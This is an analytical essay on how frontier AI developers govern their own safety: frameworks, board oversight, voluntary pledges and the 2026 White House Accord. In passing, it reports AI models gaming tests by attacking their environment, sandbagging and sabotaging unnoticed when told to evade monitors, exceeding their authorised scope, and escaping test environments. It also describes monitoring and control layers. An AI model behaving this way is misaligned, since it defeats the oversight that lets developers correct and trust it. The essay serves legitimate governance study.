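# Industry self-governance of frontier AI safety: who sets the priorities, who checks and who answers

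## What self-governance means and why industries choose it

Self-governance, which scholars more often call self-regulation, means that companies write and apply safety rules for their own work, alone or together. Chemical makers, stockbrokers, nuclear plant operators and drug companies have tried some version of it, usually alongside government regulation. Since 2023, several companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence systems have done so too.

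A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains one, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta. Few companies do this because training costs so much. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) estimates that international governance could focus on five to ten companies. By its figures, OpenAI used about 10,000 times as much computing power to train GPT-4 as for GPT-2. Another increase of that size by 2030 would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, which no university or start-up could raise.

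Outsiders know much less than a developer does about its models. Until recently, Belfield notes, governments learnt of a new frontier model when the company announced it or chose to notify them. Lawmakers have fallen back on a proxy, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The European Union's AI Act presumes "systemic risk" above 10^25 operations. This proxy is becoming less accurate because, as Ansari (2026) explains in *Beyond Training*, a model can gain ability after training, when it reasons for longer or when someone connects it to software that supplies tools and memory. Ansari also rated twenty ways of monitoring, verifying and restricting models in use. Fifteen already have commercial technology behind them, but that readiness assumes the company operating them cooperates, so outside checkers depend heavily on the firm they are examining.

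### The range of arrangements and the five powers

Ogus (1997), in *Self-Regulation*, an encyclopedia entry on the economics of the subject, described a range that runs from private arrangements without legal rules to delegated rules that the state enforces. With direct regulation added at the far end, the main types look like this:

| Arrangement | Who writes the rules | Who can punish a breach | Example |
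|---|---|---|---|
| One firm's policy | The firm | The firm itself | An AI developer's safety framework |
| Trade association's code | Member firms jointly | The association, at most by expulsion in many cases | Responsible Care, in the chemical industry |
| Self-regulatory organisation (SRO) | A private body for its members | That body, under a public supervisor in US securities law | FINRA, for US securities brokers |
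| Co-regulation | Firms or their association, with public approval or supervision | Often a public authority or court | Roof-support plans in US coal mines |
| Direct regulation | A public authority | A public authority or court | State approval of new drugs |

The boundaries between self-governance, co-regulation and government regulation are loose. A self-regulatory organization (SRO) that answers to a public commission is a kind of co-regulation, and a voluntary policy is no longer purely voluntary once a statute obliges the company to follow it, as some AI laws now do.

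A safety framework is a published policy that sets out which severe risks a developer tracks, how it tests for them and what safeguards it will then apply. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), most frameworks concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, advanced cyber capabilities and advanced autonomous behaviour. A minority also cover other risks, such as child sexual exploitation or unlawful discrimination at scale. Each company chose for itself which risks to include.

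The word "regulation" often covers five separate powers: choosing the risks to address, writing the standard, checking whether a firm meets it, imposing a consequence when it does not, and receiving the firm's account of itself. Different people can hold each power, as they did in American coal mining. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992), a book on how governments can combine public and private rules, describes how this worked for mine roofs, whose collapse was then the leading cause of fatal accidents in mines. Public rules required a plan for holding up the roof, which the mine's operator wrote and a federal agency approved. Before each shift, designated miners inspected the workings and recorded hazards in a book that government inspectors later read. When a roof fall killed one miner and injured another at the Vanhoose Coal Company, a court sentenced a mine official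 to 60 days in prison for departing from the company's own approved plan. The agency also had to answer for its decisions, and officials told Braithwaite of cases in which protests by local miners had forced it to reverse an approval.

Under a purely voluntary safety framework, the developer holds nearly all the authority over safety. It sets the priorities by deciding which risks get testing, staff and computing power, and which can delay a release. It also sets the thresholds and decides what happens when a model crosses one. It may bring in an evaluator to test the model or an auditor to check that its controls work as claimed, but it decides what they see unless a law or contract requires otherwise. Full accountability requires someone outside the developer who can judge its explanation and impose a consequence.

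### Shared reputation and free riding

One reason competitors agree to bind themselves is that the public often cannot tell them apart. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, observe that members of an industry are often "tarred by the same brush", so a few poor performers can bring regulation on everyone. Barnett and King treat this shared reputation as a type of commons, a resource that any one user can spoil for the rest. In data from the US chemical industry, they found that the harm one firm's accident did to other firms grew after a major industry crisis and shrank after the industry set up a self-regulatory institution.

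When firms share a reputation, each can free ride on the work others do to maintain it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) applies this point to frontier AI, arguing that one careless developer could devastate the whole industry, but competition gives each developer a strong incentive to cut corners and leave its rivals to bear most of the consequences. The article predicts that developers will take far less care than is efficient.

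An association that tries to prevent this faces two more problems. Poor performers may join because membership disguises them, which economists call adverse selection. Members may also adopt the code on paper without making the effort to follow it, which is moral hazard. King and Lenox add that a common code can work as a "smoke screen", since it removes differences in conduct that might have helped outsiders tell good firms from bad.

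More hopeful scholars argue that embarrassment in front of fellow chief executives, new professional norms and the exchange of good practice can all change behaviour without formal penalties. Group size also matters. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that in a small group one or two members may value the common good enough to bear more than their share of its cost. By that reasoning, self-governance is more likely to work in frontier AI, which has a handful of developers, than in the American chemical association, which had about 180 members. But King and Lenox concluded from the chemical industry's experience that effective self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions, and *Banks' Reputation Commons*, a study of the same problem in banking, also treats effective sanctions and exclusion as conditions for success.

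### An illustration with five firms

In a hypothetical industry, five firms sell the same kind of product. Each can spend 10 on a safeguard that cuts the chance of a serious accident by 2 percentage points, and one accident anywhere in the industry would cost every firm 200. A firm acting alone will not buy the safeguard, because its expected gain is only 4 (2% of 200), which is less than the 10 it would spend.

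But its four rivals also gain 4 each from the purchase, so the safeguard is worth 20 to the industry. If all five firms buy it, each pays 10 and gains 20, which gives them all good reason to vote for a rule that requires it. Once the rule passes, a firm that breaks it while the other four comply still gains 16 and pays nothing, so each firm also has good reason to break it.

A penalty can fix this. Breaking the rule saves a firm 10 and costs it 4 in extra accident risk, a net saving of 6, so the expected penalty has to exceed 6. The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance that someone catches the breach. If inspectors catch one breach in four, the fine must exceed 24.

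Now suppose that each safeguard costs 25, and that an accident would also do 1,000 of harm to people outside the industry. The five firms together still gain only 20 from each safeguard, so they vote the rule down. But an accident now does 2,000 of harm in total, which makes each safeguard worth 40 (2% of 2,000) to society as a whole. Society would be better off with the rule, even though the industry is better off without it. Stronger enforcement would not help, because even an association with perfect inspectors and unlimited fines would enforce only the rules its members had adopted. Whoever sets the priorities determines the outcome by deciding whose losses count.

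In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked when two profit-seeking firms would do this without government. In their model, each firm chooses how fast to advance while safety improves at a fixed rate. Once the leading firm gets ahead of safety, both face a growing risk of a disaster that would end their profits for good. When the risk is low, racing is an equilibrium, so neither firm gains by departing from it, but lasting mutual restraint is not. At intermediate risk, both are equilibria. At high risk, restraint is still an equilibrium but racing is not.

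So fear of a common disaster can sometimes restrain firms as a fine would. But Fudenberg and Koh found that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their internal capabilities for a time, since a longer delay lets a firm that cheats build a bigger lead before its rival responds. The firms in the model also care only about their own profits, so the 1,000 of outside harm is missing from their calculations here too. Fudenberg and Koh note that concern for social losses would make restraint easier to support. The model also fixes the pace of safety research in advance, so it doesn't predict how much firms would spend on it.

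*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies spending on safety, but only against lower-impact errors, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving bad legal advice. Competition generally pushes the businesses that use a model to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit. But even for these everyday faults, the developer that supplies the model may spend less than would maximise either industry profit or market welfare, because its fees do not capture the full value of a safer product.

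### The threat of law, and the risk of capture

Fear of legislation can lead firms to adopt a voluntary rule they would otherwise reject. In the second version of the illustration, each firm would lose 5 if all five bought the safeguard, because it would pay 25 and gain 20. The firms would still adopt the rule if they expected a new law to cost each of them more than 5 and thought the rule would prevent that law.

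Ayres and Braithwaite build a strategy for governments on this motive. Their model is a pyramid with self-regulation at the base and increasingly intrusive forms of control above it, ending in direct regulation with automatic punishment. The state prefers self-regulation but makes clear that it will impose stricter control if the industry abuses its freedom. This gives trade associations a reason to discipline members whose free riding endangers the whole industry's independence. The threat has to be believable, and a single drastic power can be less effective than several modest ones, because a company knows that an agency whose only sanction is to shut it down will hardly ever dare to do so.

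The evidence for this is suggestive at best. A survey of 96 Australian regulators identified a group that had enormous powers but almost never used them. Ayres and Braithwaite call these agencies "benign big guns" but concede that the data could not show whether they achieved more than others.

Close cooperation between an industry and its overseers risks regulatory capture, in which the regulator's decisions come to favour the firms it regulates. Economists have modelled this since George Stigler's work of 1971. Ayres and Braithwaite show that the conditions that encourage useful cooperation also encourage capture. In the Australian survey, agencies were more cooperative when they dealt with few companies in a single industry, when the same inspectors kept returning to the same firms, and when many inspectors had come from that industry. These conditions also make it easy to trade favours.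 A regulator responsible only for frontier AI would meet at least the first two from the start.

Governments can rotate inspectors or narrow their discretion, but both remedies also damage the cooperation. Ayres and Braithwaite propose "tripartism" instead. A public interest group, such as a trade union in workplace safety, would see everything the regulator sees, take part in negotiations between the regulator and the firm, and have the same right as the regulator to sue or prosecute. That group could also be captured, so Ayres and Braithwaite want rival groups to be able to compete for its place.

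### Enforced self-regulation

Braithwaite (1982) had earlier worked out a middle course in some detail in *Enforced Self-Regulation*, starting from the observation that a company's own inspectors often do a better job than the government's. At one Australian drug plant he visited, three inspectors from the parent company arrived unannounced twice a year and stayed for over a week. The government sent one inspector for one day a year, and the staff knew when to expect him. But he wrote that even when companies are more capable, they are "not necessarily more willing to regulate effectively".

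His remedy uses the company's expertise but gives its rules the force of law. The government compels each firm to write safety rules suited to its own circumstances. Citizens' groups can comment on the rules before an agency approves them or sends them back as too weak. The firm then sets up an independent internal group to enforce the rules, and government inspectors mostly audit that group. If managers overrule the group, its director must report this to the agency or face criminal liability. Breaking the approved rules is an offence, and no agency may approve rules that fall below the minimum set by the legislature.

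When Ayres and Braithwaite returned to the idea ten years later, they could cite working examples of each part, including the mine roof plans, but no complete scheme. They acknowledged its weaknesses. Firms too small to support an independent compliance group would still need ordinary inspection. Managers can always find quiet ways to make a compliance officer's life miserable. And a company's lawyers will go over its draft rules far more carefully than any official will. Ayres and Braithwaite admit they have no satisfactory answer to this last problem.

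The approval step looks especially hard for frontier AI. An agency can reject a roof plan because many engineers outside the company understand roofs. Far fewer people outside a frontier developer know its models well enough to tell when a proposed safeguard is too weak.

Ayres and Braithwaite thought that only some rules should start with the firm. They were content for each mine to draft its own roof plan under public standards, but they wanted a single national limit on coal dust in the air. They wanted that limit set after a debate that included miners, insurers and epidemiologists as well as owners, and they thought that any mine unable to meet it should close.

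## Company safety frameworks: how a developer chooses its own priorities

A frontier developer writes both kinds of rule that Ayres and Braithwaite wanted to keep apart. It drafts a plan for testing and guarding its own models, the counterpart of the roof plan, and sets the level of danger at which work should stop, the counterpart of the dust limit. Anthropic published the first such safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind later published a Frontier Safety Framework.

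Developers often revise their safety frameworks. Anthropic issued five editions between February and July 2026, ending with version 3.4. OpenAI published version 2 in April 2025, and Google DeepMind published version 3.1 in April 2026. All three frameworks rely on capability thresholds, the levels of a dangerous ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards.

### Which risks make the list

OpenAI is unusually explicit about how it chooses its priorities. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only "severe harm", defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A danger becomes a "tracked category", which OpenAI measures before each major release, if it meets five criteria: the model's ability could plausibly lead to the harm, that ability can be measured, the harm is severe, people could not already cause it with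 the tools of about 2021, and it is either immediate or irreparable.

OpenAI tracks three categories of risk: biological and chemical weapons, cyber attacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It also keeps a list of "research categories", which it studies but does not yet track. These include a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown, deliberate underperformance in safety tests, and help with nuclear weapons. OpenAI moved nuclear weapons to this list in 2025, partly because nobody can study the danger fully without classified information.

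Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds. One covers models that could help people with basic technical training make a known type of chemical or biological weapon. Another covers models that could replace the rare experts a well-funded team would need to design a new one. A third covers models that people rely on so heavily, and that have such wide access, that they could carry out sabotage with global consequences. The last covers models that could automate the work of top research teams. The policy has no threshold for cyber-attack capability, which delayed OpenAI's Astra model in August 2026. Anthropic says it wants the policy to stay focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, and it covers other dangers in separate documents.

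Other developers' lists overlap with these. Meta's 2025 framework covered cyber attacks and chemical and biological weapons, and xAI's 2025 framework covered those and loss of control over AI. The companies also borrow from one another. OpenAI says that Meta's framework helped shape its five criteria and that its own reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's. Borrowing spreads good practice, but it also makes agreement between two frameworks weak evidence that both companies reached the right answer independently.

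OpenAI's treatment of persuasion shows how much depends on the criteria. Its first framework made persuasion a separate category. Zvi Mowshowitz recalled in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the Critical threshold was a model able to convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. OpenAI removed the category in April 2025 and so no longer counted mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk, Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*.

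OpenAI argued that many of the dangers of persuasion need solutions at the level of society. It said these dangers did not fit its definition of severe harm, and that it would handle them through its rules against political manipulation and its investigations of misuse. Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, was unconvinced and replied that a problem that needs a response from society may also need one from the developer.

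OpenAI introduced the five criteria and dropped persuasion in the same edition. The requirement that harm be immediate or irreparable makes it harder to include dangers that build up slowly and spread thinly over many people, such as damage to public debate. Other developers could weigh the same danger differently, and in September 2025 Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to the thresholds it calls "critical capability levels".

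Manipulation returned to OpenAI's documents in May 2026, when the company published its *Frontier Governance Framework*. This framework has risk tiers for harmful manipulation and loss of control alongside those for weapons and cyber offence. OpenAI (2026) described the document as an explanation of how its practices align with legal requirements in California and the European Union, and added that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. OpenAI therefore seems to have brought manipulation back more because of the law than because it had reconsidered the five criteria.

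### From a test result to a safeguard

OpenAI's staff begin with automated tests, having set in advance the scores that would suggest a model has reached a threshold. They test a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, and they give it the best tools available, because a determined attacker would do the same. The biological tests cover five stages, from the first idea for a weapon to its release. If the results are unclear, OpenAI can order a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an assessment by outside experts.

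A Capabilities Report then goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders. The group weighs all the evidence, so a test score alone does not decide the outcome. A model at the "High" level makes an existing danger significantly worse, for instance by giving a novice real help in creating a known biological threat, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at the "Critical" level brings a new kind of danger and needs safeguards during development. For each Critical threshold, the 2025 text requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

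Those safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that this phrase is vague enough to fit any level of danger. OpenAI does list examples, including training a model to refuse, monitoring its use and limiting its access to the internet, but says they are not a definitive checklist. Without a fixed standard to check against, an outsider would first have to decide what "sufficiently" meant.

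Earlier editions of Anthropic's framework were more specific, defining "AI Safety Levels" that each had a list of required controls. Anthropic now considers such lists too rigid for future models and instead asks for "a strong argument" that the risk is low. It concedes that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's, and would prefer that third parties decide which arguments are adequate across the whole industry.

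For each threshold, Anthropic sets out what it plans to do itself and what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the two can differ considerably. If a model could help a well-funded team design a new biological weapon, Anthropic recommends that developers protect the model even against such a team. That would probably mean security at about "SL4", a demanding level defined by the research institute RAND. For itself, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as those it already uses against simpler weapons, applied to more kinds of request.

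Some thresholds are hard to define precisely. One way for a model to cross Anthropic's threshold for automated research is to double the pace of AI progress. Suppose that in a normal year developers triple both the computing power they use and the efficiency of their methods, for a ninefold gain overall. At double the pace, two normal years of progress would fit into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement includes a different measure, a fivefold speed-up over 2024 that lasts for several months.

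Anthropic revised its definition in April 2026 and again in July. In July it decided that the definition would not be met if AI dramatically sped up research while other factors slowed it down, keeping the overall pace of progress steady. Its reason was that the trend might simply continue. That choice is defensible for a company trying to detect runaway acceleration, but it means AI could take over much of the research without meeting the definition if something else was holding progress back.

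Companies must also decide what to do when they cannot tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research threshold then in force. It admitted that ruling out a crossing with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, much as it would have had to if the model had crossed the threshold.

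### Who decides, and who can overrule them

The two companies' frameworks assign the decisions as follows:

| Decision | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing the risk | Internal experts, in a Risk Report every three to six months | The Safety Advisory Group, whose members the leadership appoints |
| Approving a model or plan | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates |
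| Checking from above | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve a report that leans heavily on comparison with rivals | The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them |
| Amending the framework | The board, on a proposal from those two officers and in consultation with the Trust | The leadership, on the advisory group's recommendation |

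OpenAI's advisory group can only advise. The company's leadership can decide without the group, which cannot delay a decision by withholding its view. The strongest check is the board's power to reverse decisions. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation controls the company, and the Safety and Security Committee is now a committee of the Foundation's board.

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors. Since April 2026 the Trust has also had the power to order an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. Without such an order, Anthropic commits to a full outside review only when a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version leaves out important information. The Trust usually receives the report after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have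 approved it.

The board and the Trust must formally approve a report if it relies heavily on the especially tempting argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger because rivals' models are already dangerous. Two executives cannot accept that argument alone. OpenAI's framework has a related clause that lets the company lower its own requirements if a rival releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may do so only if this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

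There is little public evidence of how boards and trustees use these powers. OpenAI issued four statements about Astra between 7 August and 3 September 2026 and did not mention the advisory group, the committee or the board in any of them. A private intervention could have changed the outcome without anyone outside learning of it.

More is known about how Anthropic handled its own lapses. In October 2024 it reviewed its first year under the policy and reported several shortfalls. It had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. Anthropic judged that these shortfalls posed minimal risk. It then extended the interval between tests to six months, arguing that rushing made the tests worse.

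That reasoning may well be right, and Anthropic volunteered the information. But the same company made the rule, broke it, judged the breach and relaxed the rule. Under the current policy, a third party also checks about once a year whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were sound. Staff can report suspected breaches anonymously, and a report about the Responsible Scaling Officer can go to a board member.

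Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that outsiders are right to distrust companies that assess their own safety, given the record of self-assessment in other industries. They think greater openness would only partly help, because many important details are legitimately confidential. They therefore want independent auditors to examine unpublished material, including records of how a company makes its safety decisions.

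### Anthropic gives up its pledge to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* as it stood in May 2025, Anthropic could deploy a new model only if the model's abilities were well short of the next threshold or the required safeguards were already in place.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced that promise. Anthropic argued that developers face a collective action problem, because the danger to society comes from all of them together and one company cannot control it. If Anthropic stopped while others went ahead with weak protections, it argued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on advanced models. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought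 it likely enough to prepare for.

The new policy still promises to delay, but only under certain conditions. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a model past the automated-research threshold, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can already make such an argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. Neither promise covers a model that crosses only the thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic clarified in an April 2026 edition that it remained free to pause in other circumstances, and it now writes that it would "strongly consider" doing so.

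The second promise resembles the mutual restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model, and hidden capabilities weaken it in the same way. Anthropic itself expects that in many cases it will lack the information to tell whether its conditions apply. Neither promise would take effect in a race between several developers whose precautions are uneven or unknown, which is the situation that led Anthropic to rewrite the policy.

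In exchange, Anthropic offered more disclosure, which it presented as a way to make its decisions more transparent and accountable (Anthropic, 2026). It now publishes Risk Reports, in which it must explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify their dangers. It also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets out goals, and grades its own progress towards them. One goal is to keep and analyse records of all its critical AI development work to detect suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems. Anthropic describes the roadmap's goals as public goals rather than hard commitments.

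In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, researchers at GovAI, a research organisation, welcomed the reports and the roadmap but pointed out that both still rely largely on what Anthropic reports about itself. They feared that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. On balance, they thought it better for a company to be honest about its limits than to retain a commitment it would not honour, and they expected the overall effect to depend on how Anthropic and its competitors behaved afterwards.

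GovAI's preference for honesty is persuasive only if Anthropic would have broken its old promise when it mattered, which nobody can now find out. Even an uncertain promise had some value, because employees and the public knew in advance what would count as a failure, and abandoning the promise just before a profitable release would have embarrassed the company. Under the new policy, Anthropic must explain a decision to go ahead with weak safeguards, but that decision might not break any commitment.

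### GPT-6 Astra, from doubt to release

OpenAI faced a decision of this kind in August 2026. Over a few days, its staff tested Astra, an unreleased model, and found large advances in coding and hacking. On 7 August, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyber attacks. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended, real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal.

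Under the framework, OpenAI was to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI stopped only the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its new, stricter security controls. It also began monitoring Astra wherever the model acted as an agent, and planned tests by government agencies and selected safety organisations.

Whether this obeyed the instruction is debatable. OpenAI had not yet found that Astra was past the threshold, and the new controls might count as the safeguards it needed to specify. But in 2025 OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. On 18 August, it was still promising a revision in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that most of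 the framework dated back to 2023. The framework gave no one outside OpenAI the right to decide whether the company had obeyed the instruction.

OpenAI's cyber security precautions now took up computing power and staff time and affected release dates. The company paused some training for two weeks after an earlier security incident and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. It estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power used by the monitored work. If the monitoring system flagged a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff had to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

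People outside the company struggled to interpret the delay. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company had always said it would act if capabilities were outrunning safety and alignment (making models behave as their developers intend). Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) took this to mean that Astra was showing signs of misalignment. Two weeks later, OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date. Axios also noted that the two companies had switched roles, as Anthropic, usually the more cautious in public, had just said that its own safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary.

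OpenAI formally designated Astra as Critical on 1 September (*Path to Astra*, 2026). The model had scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that Astra might have seen some of the material in training, so it built a new test from 20 more recent flaws. During that test, Astra discovered and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led trials, it broke out of a hardened web browser to run commands on the host computer. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

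In the same announcement, OpenAI concluded that its safeguards were sufficient for release. Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also tested whether the models would cheat on very hard tasks by attacking the surrounding computer systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests and Astra in none.

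These are large improvements, but OpenAI measured them in its own tests, and about one request in twelve still got past the model's refusals. OpenAI relied on other layers, such as automatic filters and monitoring, to catch those. It would also limit Astra's advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers at first, then extend them to other security workers through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

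OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and admitted a weakness in one of those layers. Its *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra's written reasoning, which the monitors read, was less revealing than GPT-5.6 Sol's. When researchers instructed Astra to evade the monitors, it could underperform in tests undetected and sometimes carried out sabotage unnoticed. OpenAI pointed out that these conditions were artificial and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often overall. It judged the remaining risk acceptable less than four weeks after first raising the alarm, a decision its framework assigned to the chief executive or his delegate.

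### GPT-6.1 Astra held back

On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported, in a story relayed by Reuters, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October public release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. In November, OpenAI confirmed in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it had held the model back to meet its safety standards.

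Astra had crossed a published capability threshold, and OpenAI released it with added safeguards. The problem with GPT-6.1 Astra was its behavior, for which version 2 of the framework has no threshold. The framework includes a model's tendency to follow instructions only as one of several arguments, along with close monitoring and restricted permissions, that OpenAI may use to show that a misaligned model would not cause severe harm. OpenAI could therefore have tried to justify releasing GPT-6.1 Astra by adding more monitoring, but it chose to delay the release.

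The delay is good evidence that a developer will sometimes put safety ahead of a product launch even when no regulator orders it to. It is weaker evidence that the framework itself works, because the published text did not clearly require the delay. A different chief executive, or the same one under more pressure from competitors, could have released the model under the same framework.

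## Pledges made to governments, from 2023 to the White House Accord

A published safety framework is a promise that the developer can later rewrite, as Anthropic did in February 2026. Since 2023, developers have also made some of their promises to governments, at the governments' request. No regulator enforces these pledges, but a company that breaks one risks embarrassing itself in front of a president or prime minister.

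### The commitments of 2023 and 2024

Seven companies made the first set of promises at the White House in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. *Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies Make Voluntary Commitments to Manage the Risks*, published by HS Today, lists all eight promises. The companies said they would test their systems before release, partly through independent experts, and publish what the systems could and could not do. They would guard their model weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model. They also promised to share safety information, accept outside reports of security flaws, help users recognise AI-made content, study risks such as bias and loss of privacy, and build AI for problems such as cancer and climate change.

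The pledge was not legally enforceable, and Observer's *Top AI Executives Agree to White House Safeguards* (2023) predicted that it would be hard to hold the companies to it. The Biden administration said it would "continue to remind these companies of their responsibilities" while it prepared an executive order and pursued legislation. Nine more companies joined over the following year.

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies made a second set of promises, which the British and South Korean governments announced. The signatories included Samsung from South Korea, Mistral AI from France and Zhipu AI from China. They agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to define the level at which a severe risk would become intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Anthropic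 and OpenAI had begun publishing such frameworks in 2023, and the Seoul commitments spread the practice.

### How well companies kept their promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies that had joined the White House commitments. They used a detailed rubric based on the eight promises and judged each company by what it had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. Scores were especially low for protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

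A company that scored zero may still have guarded its weights. The researchers could judge only what it had made public, and a developer may have good reasons to keep quiet about its defences. But the public had no better way to check. Wang and colleagues recommended that companies making such promises also disclose how they meet them, in a form others can verify.

Anyone could check whether a company had published a framework under the Seoul commitments. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the quality of twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. Scores ran from 8% to 35%, and a company that adopted the best practices already in use across all twelve would have reached only 52%. Companies generally did not set a numerical limit on acceptable risk or name a capability at which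 they would pause development.

These grades measure quality against a stricter standard than the companies had signed, so a low score is not in itself a breach. But the missing pause thresholds concern the most demanding promise made in Seoul. Anthropic signed that promise and later gave up its own unconditional pledge to pause. Whether its new policy still satisfies the Seoul text is debatable, and neither host government had the power to decide.

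### The four layers of the White House Accord

President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, after several developers disclosed that their models had got out of test environments. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Amazon and Microsoft, which had made the 2023 commitments, did not sign.

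Each company promised four layers of "controls and audits", which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes at length:

1. Internal controls monitor what the company's models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. The controls cover areas such as cyber security and biological and chemical threats, and must ensure that models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
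2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the teams and the outside auditor, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

Suppose a model in training breaks out of its test environment. Under the first layer, the company's monitoring should raise an alarm. If it fails, the internal team should find out why and have it repaired. The outside auditor should test whether the repaired monitoring catches such escapes, and the board committee should press the executives if it does not.

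The clause about unintended access looks like a response to recent events. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, connects it to the series of incidents that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had reported. The promise to monitor models during training goes further than the 2023 commitment, which covered testing before release.

According to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, the companies were already taking some of the accord's measures in some form or had previously committed to them. For example, OpenAI already had a board committee on safety, and Anthropic used an outside checker. The dangers named in the first layer closely match the ones developers had chosen for their own frameworks. The four layers don't cover bias, privacy or AI-made content, all of which the Biden administration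 had included in the 2023 commitments.

### What the Accord leaves open

The companies promised to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, so they will set the standards that apply to them. A proposed executive order to create a public-private standards body has stalled. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the companies did not agree on a common auditor appointed by the government or on a single method of testing. Each can therefore choose its own auditor and negotiate what that auditor will see.

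Without a shared standard, an auditor can only check whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. If a developer builds a monitor to catch nine escapes in ten, an auditor could truthfully certify that it does so, even though nobody outside the company has agreed that nine in ten is enough.

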